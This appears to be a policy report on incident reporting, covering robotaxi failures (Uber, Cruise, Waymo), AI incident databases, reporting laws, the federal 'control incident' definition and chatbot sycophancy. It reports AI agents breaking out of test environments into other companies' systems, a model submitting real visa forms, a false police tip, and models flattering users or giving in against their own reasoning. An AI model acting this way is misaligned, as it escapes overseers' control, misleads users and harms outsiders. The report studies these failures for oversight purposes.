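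The employee was streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for making it more likely. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, and people who watch a machine that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention. Uber had put two employees in each car until late 2017, then cut this to one so that it could run more cars. Cameras filmed the employees, and although managers rarely checked the footage, they caught 18 people breaking the rule against phone use in the ten months before the crash. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine, but left each car with a single employee.

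Uber stopped testing the next day. When it resumed nine months later, each car carried two employees, a system monitored the driver's attention, and the top speed was 25 mph, down from 45. The new software kept track of an object's past positions and braked without the one-second wait. In Uber's simulation of the accident, the software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

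These changes addressed the causes well, but how long they lasted is less clear. In 2019 Uber expected to need four or five years to finish building a full system for managing safety risks, but it sold its self-driving unit to a rival, Aurora, in December 2020. Arizona did less than Uber. The NTSB criticised the state for letting companies test without a safety review, and for still not requiring one 20 months after Herzberg's death.

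### The federal crash-reporting order

The NTSB also wanted the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to make companies submit safety plans for testing. In June 2021 NHTSA instead ordered them to report crashes. According to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*, the order covered 108 companies. Before the order, NHTSA had relied mostly on quarterly reports that did not identify cars with automated systems.

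The order covers automated driving systems, which can do all the driving in at least some conditions, and driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a person keeps watch. Companies must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, even if the software handed over control just before impact. NHTSA has amended the order three times. The deadlines below run from when the company learns of the crash. They come from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on June 16, 2025.

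| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag going off, or a vehicle hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing, but none of the above | 5 days | No report |
| Other damage likely to exceed $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less | 15th of the next month, in some circumstances | No report |

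A company that reports late, incompletely or falsely can face fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Companies previously had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that companies had to keep staff available at weekends to meet this deadline, while the agency often didn't follow up for several days. That is a reasonable argument for a longer deadline. Dropping some reports is harder to defend. Consumer Reports criticised NHTSA for no longer requiring a report when a car using driver assistance needs towing but the crash meets none of the other criteria.

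The order has outlasted the attention that followed Herzberg's death, and in 2026 NHTSA sought to keep collecting the reports for another three years. But it is still an agency order, and it will expire in April 2028 unless NHTSA renews it.

### Why crash counts need a distance

The order requires companies to report their crashes but not how far they drove. Suppose one company's robotaxis, or driverless taxis, have the following record:

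| Year | Miles driven | Actual crashes | Reported crashes | Reported crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 million | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 million | 80 | 80 | 4 |
| 3 | 20 million | 80 | 50 | 2.5 |

Suppose a fleet's crashes quadruple in its second year while its mileage grows tenfold. A headline might report only the increase in crashes, even though crashes per mile fell by 60%. In the third year, the regulator stops requiring reports of minor crashes, and the reported rate falls again although the cars are no safer. A good measure therefore counts crashes per mile and uses the same definition of a crash every year.

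Deaths are easier to define but so rare that counting them takes a long time to become informative. American roads have slightly more than one death per 100 million miles driven. If we round this to one, software exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have a chance of about e^(−d/100) of driving d million miles without causing a death. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026) gives the distance driven in a year under the state's testing permits. Over 9 million miles, software as dangerous as a human driver would have a 91% chance of causing no deaths, and even software ten times as dangerous would have a 41% chance. Software as dangerous as a human driver would have to cover about 300 million miles before its chance of causing no deaths fell to 5%.

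Injuries are more common, so researchers can compare them sooner. A 2025 study by Kusano and colleagues in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covered 56.7 million driverless miles by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Compared with human drivers in the same cities, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injuries or deaths. The second figure is much less certain because there were few such crashes. Waymo employees did the study, but it passed peer review and outsiders can check the crash reports.

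### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car hit her too. According to Cruise, its car could not have avoided hitting her, but the software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her underneath. She suffered serious injuries.

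At a meeting with regulators, Cruise employees tried to show a 45-second video that included the dragging. Electrek (2024) reports that only part of it got through because of internet problems. thevergetoday.pages.dev adds that the employees didn't mention the dragging because they expected the video to show it, and that Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting reports that blamed their car for the accident.

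The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated and found no proof that anyone had intended to mislead regulators. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) says the firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. Cruise paid for the investigation, according to Welch's *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (2024). In November 2024 Cruise admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to pay $500,000. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for omitting that its car had dragged the pedestrian from crash reports required by the 2021 order.

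The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. In December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise, GM stopped funding the robotaxis. It said that expanding the service would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market.

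The concealment probably did Cruise more damage than the accident. A human driver had started the accident, and engineers could have changed how the software responded to a collision, as Uber's engineers had done. The incomplete reports also cost Cruise $2 million and brought criminal prosecutors into the case. But dragging the pedestrian was itself a serious fault, so the DMV might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had been candid. GM might have given up on an expensive business anyway.

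The fines were trivial compared with what GM had spent. Losing the permits was a much greater threat to Cruise, which could no longer run driverless cars in its home city. A company deciding whether to disclose an embarrassing fact probably worries more about a regulator stopping its business than about a fine of this size.

### Waymo's repairs that did not hold

Waymo's cars have a low injury rate, but they have repeatedly made the same dangerous mistakes. In November 2025, Waymo finished updating its software to stop cars from illegally passing stopped school buses. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation of 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the update had worked. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after the update. In one, a car in Austin stopped behind a bus, received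 help from a human operator in Michigan, and then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

Road works have been a similar problem. In May 2026, Waymo suspended freeway trips in several cities because its cars needed to handle construction zones better (SFist, 2026). In June it recalled almost 4,000 vehicles (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). In November three more Waymos entered a closed construction area on a freeway near San Francisco, and the DMV banned the company from the state's freeways. The department said these "recurring incursions" were an imminent hazard to the public (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then recalled its cars again. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed freeway lanes.

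Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports Waymo's reply that there were no injuries or collisions near the construction site. That is true, but NASA was also reassured by the absence of harm before the Challenger disaster, whereas California banned Waymo from freeways before anyone was hurt.

The federal order would not have revealed most of these failures, because it defines a crash as a physical impact. Police and other drivers saw what happened on the freeways, and Austin's school district recorded 19 cases of Waymos illegally passing its buses. Outsiders could watch the cars, which is how regulators found out that the repairs had failed.

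### One company's reputation or the whole field's

California treated Cruise's misconduct as specific to Cruise. The investor Reilly Brennan, quoted by techyes.pages.dev (2023), pointed out that the state had left Waymo's permits alone. Two years later the DMV greatly enlarged the area where Waymo could operate, and CBS News reported that the company was providing over a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County. By November 2026 Waymo operated in 15 American cities.

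The public may have reacted more strongly to the Uber crash than to the Cruise accident. In surveys by the motoring organisation AAA, the share of American drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% soon after Herzberg died. It barely changed from 68% in early 2023 to 66% in early 2024, although the Cruise accident happened in between. A Tesla driver using driver assistance also died in March 2018, so the Uber crash may not explain all of the earlier rise. By 2023, people could also see robotaxis from other companies working, which may have made it easier to blame Cruise alone.

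Individual failures are still leading to rules for the whole field. In July 2026 NHTSA's head told self-driving companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). The federal government is also working on requirements for how the cars behave on the road. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes state rules that let police cite the companies for traffic violations and require the companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds.

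### What AI developers could copy

A reporting requirement would work for general-purpose AI too, if it had a deadline and a clear definition of which events count. It should cover failures that do no damage, such as a model getting past its restrictions and then stopping, which is like a Waymo entering a closed lane without crashing. Penalties for omitting important facts would work here too, though Cruise's experience suggests they must be more severe than a small fine. Regulators would also need access to the developer's logs, because there may be no outside witness, such as a police officer or school bus driver, to see what the model did.

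An equivalent of miles driven would be harder to find for other AI systems. A developer could count conversations or hours of work by its AI agents, but an hour spent tidying a spreadsheet carries much less risk than an hour with access to a company's servers. Without such a measure, a rise in reported failures could mean that models had become more dangerous or that people were using them more.

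Driving software also performs a single task and doesn't conceal how it does so. The NTSB could replay Uber's recordings and see every wrong classification. But Waymo has struggled to fix mistakes that anyone on the road can see, which is a bad sign for fixing models that can tell when they are being tested.

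## AI incident databases and the duty to report

Self-driving companies must report their crashes to a regulator. For most other AI systems, the public record of failures comes from volunteers, researchers and software that scans the news. California and the EU now require developers to report serious incidents, and New York and Illinois will do so from 2027. But these laws may not cover the kind of harm done by the AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026.

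### Who keeps the records

The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. It covers harms and near harms in which an AI system played a part. Anyone can submit a news article or other report, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident. In September 2026, the highest entry number across all years on the database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page was 1,697.

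The five incidents displayed on the page give an idea of how broad the collection is. In two, police officers reportedly used licence-plate readers to track a wife or girlfriend. In the third, police accused a man of making fake sexual images of a former neighbour, and in the fourth, a man reportedly used ChatGPT to plan a knife attack. The AI system itself failed only in the fifth, when a medical note-taking tool falsely recorded that a patient took illegal drugs. Some new entries describe old events, since the knife attack happened in 2024 and police had arrested one of the officers in 2022.

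AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), a volunteer project that Charlie Pownall started in 2019, is broader still because it includes disputes over products whether or not they hurt anyone. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort reports from the AI Incident Database by type of risk, cause and severity. This makes patterns easier to see, but the tracker can't include events that the database missed.

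The OECD runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which automatically scans the news for incidents and hazards. An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm, and a hazard is one that could plausibly have led to harm. In 2026 the OECD observed that media coverage of incidents seemed to be growing but had fallen as a share of all AI news.

A newer collection focuses on incidents in which AI systems escape human control. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, set it up in February 2026 with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. According to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), the centre logged 306 incidents in July, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 so far that year. The increase may mean that AI systems misbehaved more, but news that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face that month may also have prompted people to look for other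 cases.

### What a rising count can hide

Reported attacks by hackers using AI have also increased. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public list of such attacks, includes 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to November 17. The AI did some of the attack work itself in 13 of the 2025 cases (16%) and 79 of the 2026 cases (45%). More reporting alone wouldn't raise this share unless journalists and security firms have become more interested in the most automated attacks. The list includes only attacks that people noticed and wrote up, so its counts may not reflect what happened. Of the 289 attacks listed since 2023, 201 have only one independent publisher as a source.

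The number of entries in a database depends on how much people use AI, how often it does harm, and how much of that harm someone reports:

entries = tasks × harmful events per task × share reported

Suppose people use AI agents as follows over three years:

| Year | Tasks | Harmful events per million tasks | Harmful events | Share reported | Database entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | 10 | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
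| 2 | 400 million | 5 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| 3 | 800 million | 6 | 4,800 | 2% | 96 |

In the second year, each task is half as likely to do harm, but entries quadruple because people use agents four times as much and journalists are twice as likely to write about the failures. In the third year, entries fall by about half because journalists lose interest, even though agents become slightly more dangerous and the number of harmful events more than doubles. Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that the risk per task rose in the second year and fell in the third, when it did the opposite.

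The OECD describes a fall in the share of AI news that covers incidents. That fall doesn't show that AI is becoming safer to use, because the amount of AI news doesn't measure how much people use AI. More stories about AI companies' stock prices would lower the share even if AI caused just as much harm.

The public collections also miss most incidents inside companies. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relays an Axios report that AI agents had caused at least tens of thousands of incidents at OpenAI and elsewhere. That is many times more than the AI Incident Database contains, though the definitions differ. Most of these incidents did no known harm in the outside world, so journalists had little to report. But an incident in which an agent gets past its restrictions and then does nothing harmful may reveal more about alignment than one in which a man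 uses an image generator to abuse a neighbour.

News reports seldom establish why a model behaved as it did. Finding out requires the developer's logs and often new experiments on the model. Without them, a database can show that chatbots keep giving a certain kind of bad advice, but not whether the cause was their training, their instructions or something a user typed.

### Whether recording failures prevents them

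There is little evidence that incident databases change what developers do. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists improving systems to prevent repeated harm as one use for incident reports, but listing that purpose isn't evidence that reports achieve it. A good test would check whether later models repeat failures recorded in a database less often than similar unrecorded ones. There doesn't seem to be a published study of this kind.

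The events of 2026 offer weaker evidence that disclosure helps. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that after OpenAI's break-in, developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. One company's account seems to have led others to check their records, much as a warning after the 1977 near miss at Davis-Besse might have alerted other nuclear plants. But a database entry might not have had the same effect as such a famous event. Finding more failures also doesn't show that anyone has fixed them.

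Good records can also show when a repair may have failed, as they did with Waymo and school buses. A database of AI failures could do the same if it recorded the model version involved and any repair the developer had already tried. Matias and Zhang point out that no standards yet exist for reporting or analysing AI incidents.

### Four laws and the incidents they may miss

Laws can compel developers to report information that journalists can't get. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that California requires companies to produce evidence that can inform later laws because regulating too early may entrench bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed. New York's RAISE Act and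 Illinois's SB 315 follow a similar model.

The deadlines for the American laws, and most of the definitions, are in Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*.

| Law | Applies from | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
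| New York's RAISE Act | Start of 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | August 2025 | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay |

The definitions matter more than the deadlines. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or injury.
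- A catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm. The law reserves this term for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

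An AI agent that hacks a company and steals some passwords doesn't fit the first three. It could fit the fourth, but only if the agent deceived its developer and the developer decided that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely. A developer that would rather not report could easily decide otherwise. California officials said the Hugging Face hack fell below the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance non-profit GovAI. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met that threshold, and New York and Illinois will use nearly the same one. No federal law clearly requires developers to report breakouts.

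The EU's definition is broader, but it may still not cover the break-ins. It defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Hugging Face hack arguably caused none of these. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, but it is unclear whether the company had to report the hack.

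These laws require reports only after severe harm, when there may be less time to act on the lesson. If California had applied the same standard to self-driving cars, it would not have banned Waymo from freeways until someone was hurt. Lawmakers had reason to set a high threshold, since a duty to report every odd output would overwhelm officials and burden developers. But an agent breaking out of its test environment and into another company's systems is rare and alarming enough to report even if no one is injured.

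A reporting deadline that starts at discovery also does not protect against slow detection. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to Philadelphia police in July 2026. The company did not notice until late September, so even a 24-hour deadline would not have started until then.

Matias and Zhang raise two further problems with New York's law. The law defines the models it covers partly by the money and computing power needed to train them, but the danger also depends on what an agent has access to and how much it does without supervision. And developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often cannot see what those models do. Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers showing that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If someone released such a worm, its victims and the companies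 whose computers it ran on would be best placed to report it, so Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain.

### The federal definition of a control incident

In October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), all federal agencies, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It describes incidents that the state laws largely miss and sets out ten voluntary practices. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI and does not imply that a system is smarter than people.

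The agencies define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits on it or ability to oversee it. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to do it. If an attacker tricks an agent with hidden instructions, the guidance doesn't treat the agent's response as the primary cause of a control incident. This separates misuse from misalignment, which the public databases often mix together.

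The federal definition of a control incident does not require harm to anyone outside the developer. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, applies it to a case that Anthropic disclosed. The company had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted it. The company's models filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, and officials processed none of them. No one had hacked the model, and it had not hacked the State Department, but it had left the practice environment without being told to. This looks like a control incident under the federal definition, but it would be hard to call it a critical incident under SB 53.

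The guidance separately defines a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. An example would be an agent finding a way out of its test environment just before an engineer closes that route.

The ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Developers should give agents only the access they need, limit communication between agents, and build ways to shut them down quickly. Developers should also assume that agents will often find and exploit security flaws. They should run drills and give outsiders a way to report an incident, in case the victim notices it before the developer does. After an incident, developers should preserve the evidence, look for the root cause and strengthen their controls before letting the agent resume. The last three practices are to coordinate with the people affected,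 notify the government and share information publicly.

If developers followed this advice, they would produce much of the information missing from the databases, but they don't have to follow it. The agencies have also put off creating a scale for incident severity, so two companies could still classify the same event differently.

Federal officials had begun to work on AI incidents before the Hugging Face hack, so the break-ins are not the only reason for this guidance. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports that more than 400 people attended a meeting on the subject in May, two months before the hack. The hack may have made the guidance more urgent and shifted its emphasis towards agents.

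### What GovAI would add

GovAI's brief, published a month before the federal guidance, proposes binding rules on many of the same points. The rules would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and a developer's internal use of its models. This would remove most of the doubt about whether developers must report break-ins. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent break-ins from developers' voluntary disclosures, independent researchers, government testers and the companies the agents hacked.

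GovAI also wants to specify which data developers must preserve, and to make it easier to trace an agent to the company responsible for it. Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers would then have to plan how to fix the failure, and someone would check that they had done so and share the lessons with the rest of the industry. This last step has some precedent, since developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. But Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that details of how they use the agreement were unclear.

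Requiring reports of near misses could produce more reports than a regulator can read. If developers sent 20,000 a year, one official reading ten every working day would need eight years to read a single year's reports. Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to decide how to sort the information it receives. NASA handles even more aviation reports, but it has trained analysts and decades of practice, and pilots describe fairly similar flights. An AI regulator would probably need the missing severity scale first, so that developers could send minor events in batches and serious ones immediately.

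### Why a candid report is risky

The most useful report covers what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers already knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want the same information. The company's lawyers therefore have good reason to make a report as vague as the rules allow.

Developers' legal risk when an agent acts on its own is uncertain. Fischer and Presta explain that the main federal law against hacking requires proof that someone intentionally gained access without authorisation, and that it isn't clear any person did so when the agent broke in on its own. Marcus thinks the incidents may nonetheless have been illegal. This uncertainty can discourage candour even if no court ever rules against a developer, because the company has to decide what to disclose before it knows the legal consequences.

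The size of the fines matters, but perhaps less than one would expect. Suppose a candid report would expose a developer to $10 million in expected legal costs. If the developer says nothing, it has a 20% chance of being found out and paying the same $10 million plus a $1 million fine, the most California can charge for one violation of SB 53. Saying nothing therefore costs an average of $2.2 million (20% of $11 million), much less than reporting.

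The state could make reporting cost less than silence in several ways. If the chance of discovery stayed the same, the fine would have to exceed $40 million, and if the fine stayed at $1 million, the chance of discovery would have to exceed 91%. Combining milder measures works better. If legal protection halved the cost of a candid report to $5 million and the chance of discovery rose to 50%, silence would cost $5.5 million on average and the developer would do better to report. GovAI's proposals include both kinds of measure. Preserved logs and traceable agents make concealment riskier, while a safe harbour lowers the cost of candid reporting by promising that information a company volunteers in good faith won't create legal trouble for it.

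Real companies also care about their reputations and their licences to operate. Cruise lost its permits after giving regulators an incomplete account, which hurt it far more than its fines did. Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the government, though no law clearly required it to.

Legal protection for incident reports can hurt victims, who may need a report to show that a developer knew about a danger and ignored it. If the law shielded everything a developer disclosed, the developer could report its worst failures to escape responsibility for them. Aviation rules limit this problem by shielding a pilot's report but not the evidence that the FAA finds elsewhere. A similar rule for AI could keep the report out of court but leave the developer's logs and emails available to victims. A developer that left out an important fact would lose the protection.

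Protecting those who report incidents would be harder in AI than in aviation. A pilot who reports a mistake risks losing a licence, whereas an AI developer might face thousands of claims from people its model had harmed. Pilots also report to an agency with no power over them, while developers would report to governments that regulate them, buy from them and sometimes investigate them. GovAI suggests trialling safe harbours, which makes sense because nobody knows how much protection developers would need before they reported candidly, or how much victims would lose as a result.

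The US government has started to move in this direction for cybersecurity. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that in November the White House's AI task force urged agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that report incidents and vulnerabilities in good faith. Stan's *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (2026) describes a White House memo that followed on December 7. The memo asks agencies to encourage voluntary reports and propose ways to reduce the resulting liability, although companies would still have to fix the weaknesses they report. Both measures seem designed mainly for the victims of cyberattacks. A bank that reports an attack by an AI agent might benefit, but it is less clear that the agent's developer would.

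## Chatbot harms to users, from Bing's Sydney to the state lawsuits

Chatbots tend to go along with users, even when those users are wrong or in danger. Researchers have measured this failure often enough to check whether fixes last, which incident databases seldom show. Developers have tried several times to correct it, and some companies' models now do it less, but it still comes back in long enough conversations.

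### Sydney and the five-turn limit

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, built on OpenAI's technology, to its search engine Bing. Within days it was producing replies Microsoft had not intended. It told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he was not happily married (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*). It also compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin (WHYY, *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’*).

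After the first week, Bing's team reported that 71% of users had given its answers a thumbs-up. Problems appeared in sessions of 15 or more questions. The team thought long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. The team then capped conversations at five exchanges per session and 50 a day, and cleared the model's context after each session. Only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The chatbot also began to decline questions about its feelings or Sydney.

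The cap took effect immediately, but it kept users away from the fault rather than fixing it. It also stopped outsiders from running the long conversations that could have tested Microsoft's explanation.

Microsoft may have missed an earlier warning. In November 2022 a user in India posted hostile replies on the company's support forum, attributing them to a chatbot called Sydney. Mollman could not confirm that the replies were genuine, though Microsoft acknowledged that it had been testing an earlier Sydney in India. Microsoft's chief technology officer said of Roose's conversation that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". If the forum replies were genuine, a user had already discovered such behavior outside the lab, but the warning went no further than the support forum. Something similar happened to the warning from Davis-Besse before Three Mile Island.

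Some people who worry about AI risk think Sydney shows why warning shots fail. Sydney couldn't carry out its threats, so people turned them into songs and memes. Microsoft kept patching the chatbot, and people got used to it. On this view, whether an event counts as a warning shot is a matter of interpretation, because the same event can look like proof that developers can't control their models or like a minor bug.

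But engineers can still study a failure that people find funny. The lack of a public diagnosis probably mattered more than the amusement. Microsoft explained the failure in a few lines of a post about how well the launch was going.

### How training on approval produced flattery

OpenAI gave a much fuller account of its own failure two years later. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. The software developer Simon Willison had found the company's first explanation thin but compared the second to a good post-mortem on a service outage (Willison 2025).

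That second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update went wrong. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

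A small increase in the weight given to user approval can be enough to make training reward flattery. Suppose someone asks whether to quit their job without any savings. A frank answer gets 8 points from the main signal and 5 for user approval, while a flattering answer gets 6 and 9. If approval makes up 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. Training rewards flattery whenever approval's weight is above one-third, even if nobody has asked the model to flatter users.

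The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and people who tried it in a small trial liked it. None of the tests required before release measured flattery, although staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the trial had gone well. The trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that had helped cause the flattery, so it was a poor way to detect the problem.

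OpenAI promised to test models for flattery before release and to give more weight to the judgment of hands-on testers. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even when its metrics looked good. If the company follows this rule, it will be a good example of institutional learning, because the rule applies to future models and to failures other than flattery.

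OpenAI's review is a partial counterexample to the claim, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, that developers can't diagnose such failures. It found a probable cause in the training, which is useful to any developer that trains on user ratings, though it didn't establish what had changed inside the model. But dropping thumbs-up ratings wouldn't fully fix the problem. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a study of how models respond to people seeking advice, found that the human preference datasets developers train on also tend to reward flattery.

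### Whether the flattery went away

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter less. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the standard version scored 0.052 on a test of flattery, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. In early trials with real users, flattery was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

OpenAI had used a flattery score as a reward in training, so the model may partly have learned what the grader looks for. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, also raises Carlsmith's worry that penalising a behaviour may only hide it, but still considers less blatant flattery a large improvement for now.

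Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an AI classifier to look for flattery in about 38,000 real conversations in which people wanted personal advice. Claude flattered people in 9% of them, and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship problems that included this sort of pushback. In a test built from real conversations where older models had given in, Claude Opus 4.7 flattered people half as often as its predecessor when the subject was relationships, and less often on other subjects too. Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training, because it changed many things at once.

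Its assessment of a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, shows why such results are hard to interpret. Anthropic found much less flattery than in the previous Sonnet, but slightly more replies that were too discouraging. The new model was also much more likely to say it was being tested, so it may behave differently with real users.

Studies from outside the companies are less encouraging. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for what the user was already inclined to do than against it, and there was no significant trend after 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that flattery became less common over three generations of Google's Gemini models but reduced an answer's truthfulness more when it occurred.

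*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding test. One AI model played a stubborn user who held a false belief or a stereotype and made a new argument every turn, for up to 25 turns. The model under test counted as giving in only if it stated the belief as a general truth in its own voice. The table shows how often that happened.

| Model | False belief, within 5 turns | False belief, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
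|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The false-belief columns include a few cases, at most 8% for any model, in which the model didn't give the correct answer even at the start. Microsoft's limit in 2023 was also five turns. A cap like that would have hidden more than half of GPT-5.6 Terra's failures without improving the model.

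When the models gave in, their written reasoning still contained the right answer in 50% to 89% of the cases that Tang and colleagues could check, depending on the model and the type of question. In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek's model reasoned that agreeing would be a lie and planned to add a correction, but then agreed and left the correction out, a failure that more knowledge would not have fixed. Emotional appeals were the most effective, weakening the model's position 44% of the time, compared with 20% for appeals to logic.

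Few real users are this persistent, and an AI model judged the replies, though it agreed with a human on 88% of a sample. Still, the results suggest that developers have made flattery rarer in ordinary use without removing the tendency. Tang and colleagues think models resist stereotypes better because developers train them to, while models get no comparable training to stick to ordinary facts. If so, the repair would be narrow, but Anthropic's finding that training on relationships also helped with other subjects suggests that repairs can sometimes spread.

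Kindness is also easy to mistake for flattery. *ELEPHANT* found that models offered emotional validation in 76% of cases, compared with 22% for humans. *FIGS* (2026) objects that this measure penalises warmth, so a cold reply can score well. *ELEPHANT*'s finding on personal conflicts is harder to dismiss. When most human readers thought the person describing the conflict was in the wrong, the models took that person's side 42% of the time on average.

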